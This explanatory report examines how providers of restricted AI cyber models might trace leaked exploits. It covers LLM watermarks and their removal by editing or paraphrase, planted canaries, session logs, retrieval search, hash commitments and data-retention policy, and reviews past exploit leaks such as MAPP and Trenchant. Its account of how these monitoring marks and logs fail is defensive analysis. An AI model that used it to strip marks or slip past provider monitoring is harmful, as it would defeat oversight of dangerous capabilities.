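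Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite existing text and code while adding a watermark. With one mid-sized model, Llama 3.1 8B, the typical marked passage from English Wikipedia had a score that unmarked text would reach only about once in 6,500 tries, compared with about once in five for the typical piece of marked code. The Wikipedia passages were several times longer, which explains only part of the gap.

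Fernandez and colleagues could strengthen the mark in code by making the model choose less predictable tokens, but then the code broke more often. At the normal setting, 92% of the programs rewritten by the 8B model passed their tests, and the detector caught 3% of those at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the setting with the least predictable tokens, the detector caught 29%, but only 71% of the programs still worked. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the detector caught almost none at any setting. A better model's token choices are more predictable, which leaves less room for a mark. Restricted cyber models are far more capable than either of these, so their code is probably even harder to mark. But the models in this test were rewriting short solutions to programming exercises. A model that writes a long exploit from scratch has more choices to make, at least in its comments and variable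 names.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that when nearly every token is this predictable, no known watermark that is undetectable without the key has a meaningful guarantee of surviving edits.

Another approach puts the mark in the structure of finished code, where the same steps can often be arranged in several equivalent ways. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested this on Python programs that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had written for 250 problems. For the GPT-4.1 programs, the results after most kinds of structural change were between 95.6% and 100%, though one kind lowered the figure to 78.8%. Every file had room for at least 32 bits, and longer files could repeat each bit more often. That would be enough to number 5,000 users, and it makes this probably the most promising kind of mark for an edited copy of an exploit. A reimplementation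 would not contain the mark, because its own programmer chose its structure.

### How often detectors find a mark

Published detection rates mean little without the length of the text and the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Loosening the detection threshold catches more marked texts but also raises the false-positive rate, so more innocent people are accused.

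Detection rates for unedited prose are good but not perfect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark built into some of a model's components and detected it in 92.5% of texts from 300 tokens each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sander and colleagues used a threshold ten times stricter on answers in five languages, which averaged 150 tokens, and detected 63.3%. The code results below come from the normal setting and include only programs that still worked.

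| What the detector examined | Typical length in tokens | False-positive rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited prose, *WoE Wrote It?* | 300 | 1% | 92.5% |
| Unedited answers in five languages, Sander and colleagues | 150 | 0.1% | 63.3% |
| Code rewritten by an 8B model, Fernandez and colleagues | 80 to 180 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Code rewritten by a 70B model, Fernandez and colleagues | 80 to 180 | 0.1% | 0% |

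Light editing does limited damage to the watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the worst case for a strict version of their scheme, in which the model writes only green tokens. If an editor who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens, each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because each token's list depends on the token before it. That still leaves 600 green tokens and a z of 6.3. An editor who only shortens sentences and corrects names would do less harm.

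The effect of paraphrase is harder to sum up in one rate because it depends on how much of the old wording the paraphraser keeps. Fu and Russell found that their marks were still recognisable after a model had rephrased the text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, consider marks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged especially weak against paraphrase and in short texts, and try to strengthen them by applying several keys at once. Each added key strengthens the combined signal but also interferes with the others, so beyond a certain number, adding keys stops helping. *CORE-BREW* (2026) notes that editing and paraphrase can also damage the embedded bits. A damaged mark may therefore still show that a model wrote the text but no longer show for whom.

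The false-positive rates may also be unreliable. The formula for z treats each token as an independent coin toss, but real text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that names him thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once, but this does not always solve the problem. In *ChainMark* (2026), a threshold that should have flagged 1% of unmarked texts flagged 2.07%, and recalibrating on real samples reduced this to 1.17%. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each method, chose the one that behaved best on unmarked text, and checked it against 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider that wants to use a mark as evidence against a customer would have to do something similar with security reports and exploit code, which constantly repeat the same names and commands.

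*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently determined person can remove any watermark while preserving the quality of the text. According to the paper, weaker marks are still useful against accidental leaks and people who make little effort to remove them. Many leaks are probably of that kind. Someone who passes on only what they learned has no watermark to remove and does not need to know that there was one.

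### Planted strings and variations in wording

A canary can be much simpler than a watermark. The provider might put an odd variable name in the exploit that Ines receives, or an eight-character string in a comment. Eight random letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so the same string is very unlikely to appear in a leaked file by coincidence. One short string is enough even in code, where a statistical watermark would need many hundreds of tokens. An identifying string in leaked proof-of-concept code was an important clue in a 2012 leak from Microsoft. However, a canary is lost if someone forwards only a part that doesn't contain it, whereas a watermark runs through the whole text.

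Variations in wording lie somewhere between the two. A report might say "does not check" to one user and "fails to verify" to another. Two equivalent wordings at each of six places give 64 versions, enough for 50 organisations, and thirteen places give 8,192, enough for 5,000 people. Each place that survives in a leaked excerpt halves the number of candidates on average. If an excerpt contains only five of the thirteen, about 156 of the 5,000 people remain. That is too many to identify the leaker, but the list could be useful alongside a log.

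This idea is older than language models. Fernandez and colleagues trace it to methods from the 1990s that altered the spacing between characters, followed by synonym substitution and changes in word order. They estimate that such edits can carry one or two bits per sentence, so a report would need roughly seven to thirteen sentences to identify one of 5,000 people. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, used a model to make similar edits. One of their marks favours a small set of chosen words, and another changes the tense of sentences or switches them between active and passive.

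None of these marks survives if someone passes on only the meaning. The provider chooses "does not check" and "fails to verify" because they mean the same thing. If Ines describes the flaw to a colleague over lunch, the colleague learns that Tarnpack uses the length in the header without checking it, which she could have learned from either version of the report. The eight-character code is even less likely to be passed on, because nobody needs it to understand the flaw.

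The most likely exception is a memorable name for the flaw. If the model's report coins one, people may keep using it in conversation and even in new code. A provider could give different users different names. But anyone who describes the flaw without using the name does not pass on the mark. Only a difference in the facts themselves could survive such a retelling, and giving users different facts would change what they learn.

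### Marks tied to meaning

Some watermarks, called semantic watermarks, are designed to follow the meaning of a text so that they survive paraphrase. In one version, a second model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A secret key divides the space of these numbers into allowed and forbidden regions. The writing model keeps generating candidate sentences until one falls into an allowed region. If someone replaces a few words, the sentence's numbers change only slightly, so it usually stays in its region. Sander and colleagues accept that such marks are more robust but left them out of their comparison because the extra encoder makes them harder to deploy.

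Suppose the restricted model has marked its report on Tarnpack in this way, and someone rewrites the report sentence by sentence. The mark may well survive, which is an advantage over a green list. But a short summary has too few sentences to score high. The formula for z now uses sentences instead of tokens, so if half the space is allowed, a text of three sentences scores at most about 1.7, even if all three are in allowed regions. Reaching 4 would take 16 sentences, all in allowed regions, so a description of a flaw that fits into a text message is too short.

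A new exploit poses a more basic difficulty than length. A semantic watermark depends on choices the model made, such as whether to begin with the header or the memory error, or whether to mention a second affected product. The programmer who writes the new exploit doesn't need those choices, only the flaw itself, which the model did not choose. Tarnpack trusts the length in its header no matter who examines it, and any exploit for the flaw has to use that fact.

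For the same reason, a better encoder would not help. An encoder that could recognise the idea behind an exploit, no matter who wrote the code, would also recognise it in the work of a researcher who had found the flaw independently, so it could not distinguish a leak from a rediscovery. Only details that the flaw does not determine can separate Ines's copy from other people's knowledge of the flaw, and a reimplementation can leave out all of them and still work.

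### Traces in models trained on marked text

Watermarks can spread through training as well as through copied text. When a developer trains a new model on the output of a watermarked one, the new model may begin to write with a faint version of the same watermark. Tom Sander and others at Meta described this effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), and it is still usually called "radioactivity".

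Training adjusts a model to predict the next token in its examples more accurately. If the examples contain more green tokens than chance would produce, the new model learns to give green tokens a slightly higher probability. It is never given the key or the lists, but over thousands of examples it picks up some of the preferences that the key produced. The key holder can then run the ordinary test on the new model's output.

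Liu and colleagues later measured how much of a watermark carries over to models trained on marked answers. The marked answers had a z-score of about 20, and the trained models' own output scored about 6, still above the threshold of 4. If the texts were equally long, about 30% of the surplus of green tokens carried over. Liu and colleagues still call this a weak watermark, because a model with extensive knowledge of its own does not always reproduce the pattern.

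Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found a similar loss when they trained one Llama 3 8B model on the marked output of another. They measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, which would be 50% by guessing. It was 99% for the original model and 84% for the one trained on its output. When the lists depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, the trained model barely learned the pattern and its score fell to 54%.

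Further training on other text weakens the trace. Xue and colleagues designed a mark to be easier for a model to learn and harder for it to forget. After 300 steps of additional training, the detector still caught 70% of the model's output at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 37% after 1,500 steps. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%.

Radioactivity is mainly useful against someone who collects a restricted model's output in bulk to build a competing model. Fernandez and colleagues also cite work that detected marked documents a model had only consulted while answering a question, which is closer to the Tarnpack case. If the outsider pastes the marked report into a freely available model and asks for help, some of the report's phrasing may reappear in the answer. But if the outsider had only a tip in Ines's own words, the model would have no marked text to repeat.

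Ines is unlikely to pick up even a faint trace of the watermark from reading, because the green list changes with every preceding token. A word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", so she can't pick it up as a general preference for certain words. She would have to absorb thousands of tiny preferences for one token after another, and a model needs many examples and a training process built for prediction to learn even some of them. Ines read one report and remembers that Tarnpack relies on a number it should check. If she happens to repeat a few words from the report, the test can count them, but they are far too short a sample to score.

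## What the provider's logs can show

When Ines describes the Tarnpack flaw in her own words, her description contains none of the model's marks, but the provider may still have a record of the session in which she learned of it from the model. Later edits to the text don't change that record. An investigator who knows which flaw leaked can start building a recipient set by searching for every account that received it, even when no sentence or line of code matches.

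### What a session leaves behind

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source software for flaws. Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

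If Ines works this way, the provider's log records nearly all of the work. The model runs on the provider's servers while Tarnpack runs on her company's machine, so each test result has to go back to the model in the next prompt. The log can then show when each piece of knowledge first appeared. For example, it might show that the model first mentioned the unchecked length at 10:40, crashed the program at 11:15 and finished the exploit at 16:30. If only the hint about the unchecked length leaked, anyone who saw the screen at 10:45 already knew enough to leak it.

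A thorough search for flaws leaves many sessions in the log. Anthropic ran about a thousand sessions on OpenBSD for under $20,000, and the one that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Anthropic then gave each bug report to a new session and asked whether the flaw was real and interesting. The same flaw can therefore appear in one session's output and another's prompt, so the investigator should search both prompts and outputs.

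A flaw in a prompt may also mean that the user already knew about it. Suppose an outsider with an ordinary account pastes in only Tarnpack's header routine from the library on the eighth day and asks whether it checks the length. That would be good evidence that someone had tipped them off. But the provider would need some luck to find it, since the outsider may be using another company's model or one on their own machine.

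The log also can't show what anybody read. If Ines's search produced three hundred reports, she may never have opened the one about Tarnpack.

### Five leaks, five searches

Suppose 40 members have had the model examine Tarnpack. Ines's session found the unchecked length, and so did a session at a bank. A session at a telecoms company found a different error in the same header routine. What the log returns depends on what reached the outsider:

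| What reached the outsider | What the investigator searches for | Sessions returned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Any long passage, word for word | Ines |
| Edited copy | Surviving phrases and lines of code | Probably only Ines |
| Reimplemented exploit | Reports of the flaw that the exploit uses | Ines, the bank |
| Written description | Reports of the same flaw | Ines, the bank |
| Bare hint | Reports of anything wrong in the header routine | Ines, the bank, the telecoms company |

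The vaguer a leak is, the more people could have been its source. The exact copy can be traced to one session because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the bank's report explains the same flaw in different sentences. The hint could also have come from the telecoms company, whose engineers could have said "have a look at how Tarnpack reads its headers" without having heard of the unchecked length.

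The investigator first has to establish which flaw a reimplemented exploit attacks. One way is to repair only the flaw that Ines's session reported and run the exploit again. If it stops working, it depended on that flaw. Xiao and colleagues used much the same check to grade proofs of concept in their Firefox test.

Some exploits need several flaws at once, which can narrow the list of accounts considerably. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take over a Linux machine. If a leaked exploit used three flaws that were all under embargo, and only one account had received all three, that account would be worth a close look. The outsider could still have put the exploit together from several sources, or found one of the flaws independently.

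### Search by meaning

A word-for-word search is no use for a description in someone else's words. The usual starting point for this problem is Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They wanted to recognise AI-written text after another model had rephrased it, and proposed that the provider keep every output and search the collection:

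1. An encoder, the kind of model that semantic watermarks rely on, turns each stored output into a list of numbers.
2. The encoder does the same with the suspicious text.
3. The program compares the new list with every stored list and keeps the highest similarity score.
4. If that score is above a chosen threshold, the program treats the text as the model's.

The similarity between a suspicious text y and a stored output yᵢ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

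similarity = (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

An unchanged copy scores 1, and rewriting usually lowers the score. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as with a watermark.

In a collection of 15 million outputs, the search detected 97.3% of rephrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a smaller test with answers of about 300 tokens, the search detected 95.2% of one model's answers after the heaviest rephrasing, while a watermark was still detectable in 55.8%.

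Krishna and colleagues got the 95.2% with BM25, an older search method that compares words and gives rare ones more weight. The encoder scored 75.4% in the same test. Their rephrasing model evidently left many distinctive words in place. A description of the Tarnpack flaw would also keep such words, because it is hard to explain the flaw without "Tarnpack", "header" and "length". Searching for those words finds the right sessions, but the bank's report contains them too.

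They also counted a passage as recognised if any stored output scored above the threshold, whether or not the passage came from that output, so their success rate doesn't quite measure attribution. This makes little difference when deciding whether a student used a chatbot, but it matters in a leak investigation, where matching the bank's session instead of Ines's would identify the wrong suspect.

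Short texts are also difficult. With only 20 tokens, BM25 identified fewer than a quarter of the rephrased passages, and its results levelled off at about 50 tokens. The hint about headers is about a dozen tokens long. The search also became less accurate as the collection grew, falling from 90.0% with one million outputs to 80.4% with 15 million for the Wikipedia-style passages.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of rewriting cut the accuracy of such searches by 75% in a later test. It was unclear whether the search had failed to recognise the meaning or the rewriting had changed it. This is easier to determine for a software flaw than for an essay, because an expert can check whether both texts describe the same mistake in the code.

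All these tests used prose, so to match an exploit to a session, an investigator would probably have a person or a model describe the flaw in words and then search with that description. A provider can also exclude many sessions with simpler filters, such as the library's name and the date, and have a model read the rest. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing all of ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. A restricted model with a few thousand users should need far less.

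Secrecy is a bigger worry than cost. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so a searchable record of its sessions would be very valuable to an attacker. Anyone who can read that record, including the provider's staff, also joins the recipient set. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automatic warning, and each access is recorded in a separate log that they cannot alter. A fair investigation of the Tarnpack leak would check that log too.

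### When the search returns a crowd

Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic told each of its sessions to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Members working separately don't divide up the files this way. If forty of them use similar models to examine a popular library, an easy flaw may turn up in most of their sessions and a subtle one in only one or two.

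People other than vetted users might also receive it. Since September, Anthropic has let customers use Fable 5.1, a generally available model, to find vulnerabilities but not to write exploits, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A search limited to the restricted programme would miss those customers, as well as anyone who found the flaw with another company's model.

Dates can shorten the list. If the outsider clearly knew about the flaw on the ninth day, a session on the tenth cannot have been the source. Sessions shortly before the ninth day are not automatically more suspicious than older ones, because the leak may have happened earlier and only been noticed that day. How likely each remaining account is to be the source depends partly on how many people outside the list could have found the flaw on their own.

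### Proving what was known by a date

The log can count as evidence only if people trust it. An accused member might suspect that the provider changed a date or added a session afterwards. Cryptographic commitments can rule out some of these changes without revealing what the log contains.

A commitment uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find two files with the same string. If someone publishes the string today and the file next year, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file existed when the string was published.

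Anthropic did this with its Mythos findings. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 SHA-3 hashes, seven of vulnerability reports and eight of proofs of concept. The flaws affected browsers, phones, the Linux kernel and other software, and most were still unpatched. Anthropic promised to release each document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the hashes prove very little until then, because the files behind them could be empty.

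If the provider had published a hash of the Tarnpack report on the day Ines received it, it could release the report after the patch and prove that it had the finding nine days before the outsider did. This proof would not connect the outsider to Ines, the bank or anyone else, because the report's hash would be the same whether or not someone had leaked it, and whoever that was.

A hash can be more useful for clearing someone. If the outsider published a hash before Ines's session began, and it matches a description of the same flaw, the outsider cannot have learned of the flaw from that session. A provider could also publish a daily hash of its whole log, which would make it hard to insert an incriminating session later.

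Very short secrets need a long random string added before hashing. Otherwise, if someone hashed only the name of the file containing a flaw, an attacker could hash every filename in the library and see which one matched.

### Where the record ends

The provider's log covers Ines's finding only as far as her screen. Her two colleagues read the report there, so the log has no entry for either of them. Her employer's email and document systems may show more, but the provider does not hold those records. The provider also has no record when a member lawfully passes on a finding, as Glasswing's partners have been free to do since May. If the bank told twelve smaller banks, the provider would have to ask for their names.

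The logs may not even show who at a company was using the model. Staff using OpenAI's Daybreak can sign in individually or send requests with a project key, which several people may share. OpenAI's developer guidance also describes an identifier for each user that an organisation can attach to its requests. If the organisation has not set this up, the log may identify only the organisation.

Sometimes the person using an account has no right to it. In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised people used a contractor's access to Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). Anthropic was investigating, and said it had no evidence that the problem extended beyond an outside vendor's environment. The log would presumably have shown the contractor's name. If a flaw had leaked from those sessions, an investigator who trusted that name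 would have accused the wrong person.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through stolen business credentials and explains that it is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. An investigator could look for signs of such misuse by comparing the suspicious session with the account's normal hours, networks and subjects, but only if somebody kept the records.

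Many business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. When OpenAI introduced an early restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, it warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that access "may come with limitations", especially for customers with zero retention. The News International took this to mean that users in the higher tiers might have to give up zero retention. That is a fair reading, although OpenAI was less definite.

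Anthropic was stricter, requiring retention from 9 June for Mythos 5 and similarly capable models on every platform. Customers who used them through Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to agree to let AWS keep their data and share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days and then deleted automatically, unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep them.

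Thirty days is enough for the Tarnpack leak, which came to light on day nine. But an embargo can last 90 days, and if the outsider had appeared on day 60, the model's report to Ines might already have been gone. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule to detect misuse visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different attempts to get around a safeguard, and did not design the period around embargoes. Keeping the data until each flaw is patched would help investigators more, but it would leave details of more undisclosed flaws in storage for longer.

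Both companies have since moved towards letting customers hold the records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted their policies on 19 August, when OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. This system looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more. Approval under the current Daybreak terms does not include zero retention, but a customer that has zero retention can use even GPT-6 Cyber once the new system is in place.

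Anthropic announced a similar arrangement on 1 September. The Stack noted that customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies. Warnings go directly to the customers. Anthropic has offered this for its Fable models, so members using Mythos may still be under the 30-day rule.

If Ines's employer held the only copy of the log, the provider might know that the company had used a cyber model that week but not that the model had found anything in Tarnpack. An alert about serious cyber activity would add little, since such activity is a red team's normal work. The investigator would have to ask the company under suspicion for the evidence. A company that wanted to clear its name might hand it over, but a refusal would prove little, since a bank, for example, might refuse for ordinary legal reasons. If the customer sent the provider a hash of each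 day's log, the customer could keep the contents private but couldn't change them unnoticed after a leak came to light.

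## How the sources of past exploit leaks were identified

Long before AI models could write exploits, companies were sharing them with small groups of trusted people, and some leaked. The best-documented cases come from a Microsoft programme for security firms and from Trenchant, a contractor that builds hacking tools for governments. In both, traces in the code showed which organisation the exploit came from. Identifying the company or person who leaked it took other evidence, much of which is still secret.

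### A case number in the code

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told approved security firms about flaws shortly before Microsoft patches them, so their products can block attacks from the first day. At the time of the 2012 leak, partners received an explanation of each flaw, steps to trigger it, advice on detecting it and a proof of concept, according to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*. These materials were close to what the model gave Ines, but did not include a finished exploit.

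On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating a computer from somewhere else. A worm could have used the flaw to spread between computers. Two days after the patch, a proof of concept that could crash a computer but not take it over appeared on a Chinese website. In *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012), Microsoft acknowledged that the details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received.

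Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised part of the code as his own. In May 2011 he had sold his finding to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. His submission included a data packet built to trigger the flaw. ZDI built an exploit around the packet and gave it to Microsoft in August, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak*. Redmondmag's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* puts the handover in June. In November, Microsoft built its own test program from the packet.

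The file on the Chinese website contained Auriemma's exact packet. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure*, he added that someone had compiled the program in November 2011 and that it contained the text "MSRC11678". MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, and 11678 was one of its case numbers.

These details narrowed the possible sources in stages. Anyone who had worked out the flaw from the patch would almost certainly have built a different packet, so the file must have come from someone who had handled Auriemma's submission. That could have been Auriemma, ZDI, Microsoft or a MAPP partner. But Auriemma and ZDI had handed over their versions months before Microsoft compiled this one, which left Microsoft and its partners. Auriemma concluded that the leak happened after Microsoft had sent the program to the partners. ZDI was sure that it had not leaked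 the code. When critics objected that it couldn't rule out a leak by its own people, it replied that it had confirmation of where the code had come from.

The case number worked much like a canary, although it was probably just a label left over from testing. It identified the flaw and the company handling it, but not the recipient. If every partner received the same file, any of them could have been the source.

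In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firewall maker, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Wee wrote only that Microsoft had discovered the breach while investigating the disclosure. iTnews reported that DPTech had leaked the code, which is a natural reading of the announcement but goes further than Wee did. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak to DPTech or exactly what the company had done. Microsoft may have given partners slightly different files, checked who had downloaded them, or obtained an admission. It has not published how it narrowed the search from all its partners to one, which is the part of the investigation a provider would most like to copy.

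If someone at a partner had only described the flaw to a hacker, who then wrote new code, that code would not have contained the packet, the date or the case number. The timing would have proved little, because the patch was already public and researchers were racing to build the first proof of concept. Auriemma wrote that he had held back his own for a few days because he was curious who would win.

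### Similar code in 2021, suspicious dates in 2025

Microsoft faced the same question in 2021 about Exchange, its email server software. It sent partners proof-of-concept code for several flaws on 23 February. A new wave of attacks began on about 28 February, before Microsoft released the patches on 2 March. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled the code that partners had received, and that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak.

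Resemblance is much weaker evidence than a case number, because any two exploits for the same flaw share whatever the flaw requires. Other hackers had also been using the Exchange flaws since January, weeks before the partners heard about them, so the later attackers could have got their tools or knowledge from those hackers. Microsoft did not publicly name a partner.

The public evidence was even weaker in the 2025 case, which involved SharePoint, software that organisations use to store and share documents. The dates below come from Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025) and from Krebs on Security (2025).

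| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher attacks SharePoint successfully at Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest |
| 24 June | MAPP partners receive a first notice about the flaw |
| 3 July | Partners receive a second notice |
| 7 July | Partners receive a third notice, and the first known attacks begin |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch that only partly works |
| 18 July | The security firm Eye Security sees attacks on a large scale |
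| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency patch |

The attacks of 7 July are the most useful for tracing the leak because they came a day before the patch, so the attackers cannot have worked from it. The large wave eleven days later is much less informative, since by then anyone could have studied the patch and noticed what it had failed to fix. The third notice is also an unlikely source because the attacks began the day it was sent. The first notice, however, had given a dishonest partner almost two weeks to prepare an attack.

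Dustin Childs of ZDI told Reuters that the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to create the exploits. He may be right, but the contest in May had also shown publicly that an attack on SharePoint was possible. That vague hint gave skilled attackers weeks to look for the flaw themselves. Other people also knew the details, including people at Trend Micro, which owns ZDI and runs the contest. Childs therefore worked for an organisation that had received the details, so he was not quite an outsider.

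Childs also noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, and Microsoft attributed attacks to two groups linked to the Chinese state and a third based in China. This fits a leak from a Chinese partner, but it fits other explanations nearly as well. State hackers are among the people best able to find such a flaw themselves, and they could also have stolen the notice from a partner in another country. To judge how strongly the dates suggest a leak, an investigator would need to know how often outsiders independently find a flaw within a few weeks.

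Bloomberg reported in late July that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. Microsoft declined to name any firm and said it constantly reviews its partner programmes. In August it reduced what some partners receive, but this does not mean it found that one of them had leaked.

### The Trenchant thefts

Trenchant belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked there and became its general manager in October 2024, stole at least eight of its tools over three years. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. The tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in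 prison.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports, citing court papers, that the executive copied the company's tools from a secure network to a portable drive, then removed information that pointed to him or his employer. Even so, the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant confirmed that an outside broker was selling a component of one of its products.

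Williams himself recognised that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that US officials later said Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

The published accounts don't cover how Trenchant recognised its component. The simplest explanation is that somebody compared it with the company's own code. Williams could delete a name, but he was selling working software, so most of the code was still as Trenchant's programmers had written it. An edited copy of the Tarnpack exploit might be recognisable in the same way, but a reimplementation would not.

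Recognising the component showed that it came from Trenchant, but many people could have taken it. Employees had access to the network, and some government customers may have had the same tools. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the person running it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. The only irregularity it found was that a former employee had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay offline.

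In February 2025, Williams told a developer on a video call that Trenchant was suspending him on suspicion of working for another firm. The company later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) recounts that the developer called himself a scapegoat. It is unclear whether Williams deliberately steered suspicion towards him, and whether the stolen tools included any Chrome exploits.

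If the developer was right about his access, the company could have cleared him of stealing the Chrome exploits by checking who could open them. This is the same kind of check as asking which accounts received the Tarnpack report, and it works only if someone trustworthy does it. Williams, the thief, was supervising the inquiry and could see all activity and logs on the secure network, which were its best evidence.

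The FBI had meanwhile begun its own investigation. When agents interviewed Williams on 2 July 2025, he explained how an insider might get code out of the network without raising an alarm, describing the method he had used himself. He confessed on 6 August, after agents confronted him with receipts for cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker, and evidence that he had used anonymous email accounts.

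All the evidence in that confrontation concerned the sale. Williams had negotiated a price for each tool, signed contracts under a false name and moved the payments into bank accounts he controlled. In one case he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A leak without a sale leaves far fewer records. If Ines told a friend about Tarnpack over lunch and asked for nothing, the FBI would have no contract or payment to find.

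How the FBI first came to suspect Williams is still unknown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) lists the charges and the property he stood to lose, but does not describe the investigation. The department's announcement of the guilty plea credits an "extensive investigation" by the FBI's Baltimore office. Agents might have started with the money, the access logs or an informant at the broker. Each starting point would suggest a different lesson for an AI provider, so the case is weak evidence for any one tracing method.

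### Recognising an author by the code

Williams could recognise his own code, and researchers try to recognise strangers' code by looking for habits that persist from one exploit to the next. In a 2020 study, the security company Check Point attributed 16 Windows exploits to two authors, nicknamed Volodya and PlayBit. It relied on details such as unusual fixed values and the technique an author preferred when several would have worked. This method links exploits to one another and sometimes to a seller's nickname, but it cannot show how a particular customer got them.

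A more recent case shows how much evidence such a comparison needs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that three groups had used during 2025. The first was a customer of a surveillance company. A suspected Russian espionage group then used the kit against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial sites. Google recognised the kit each time by its framework, the shared code that chooses and launches the exploits. The criminals once installed a test version that still contained the developers' internal names, including Coruna.

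Two of the exploits used flaws known from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the security company Kaspersky discovered on its employees' iPhones in 2023. This suggested a common author but did not establish one. As Kaspersky researcher Boris Larin (2026) pointed out when the company published its own analysis, other programmers could have written exploits for those flaws once they were public.

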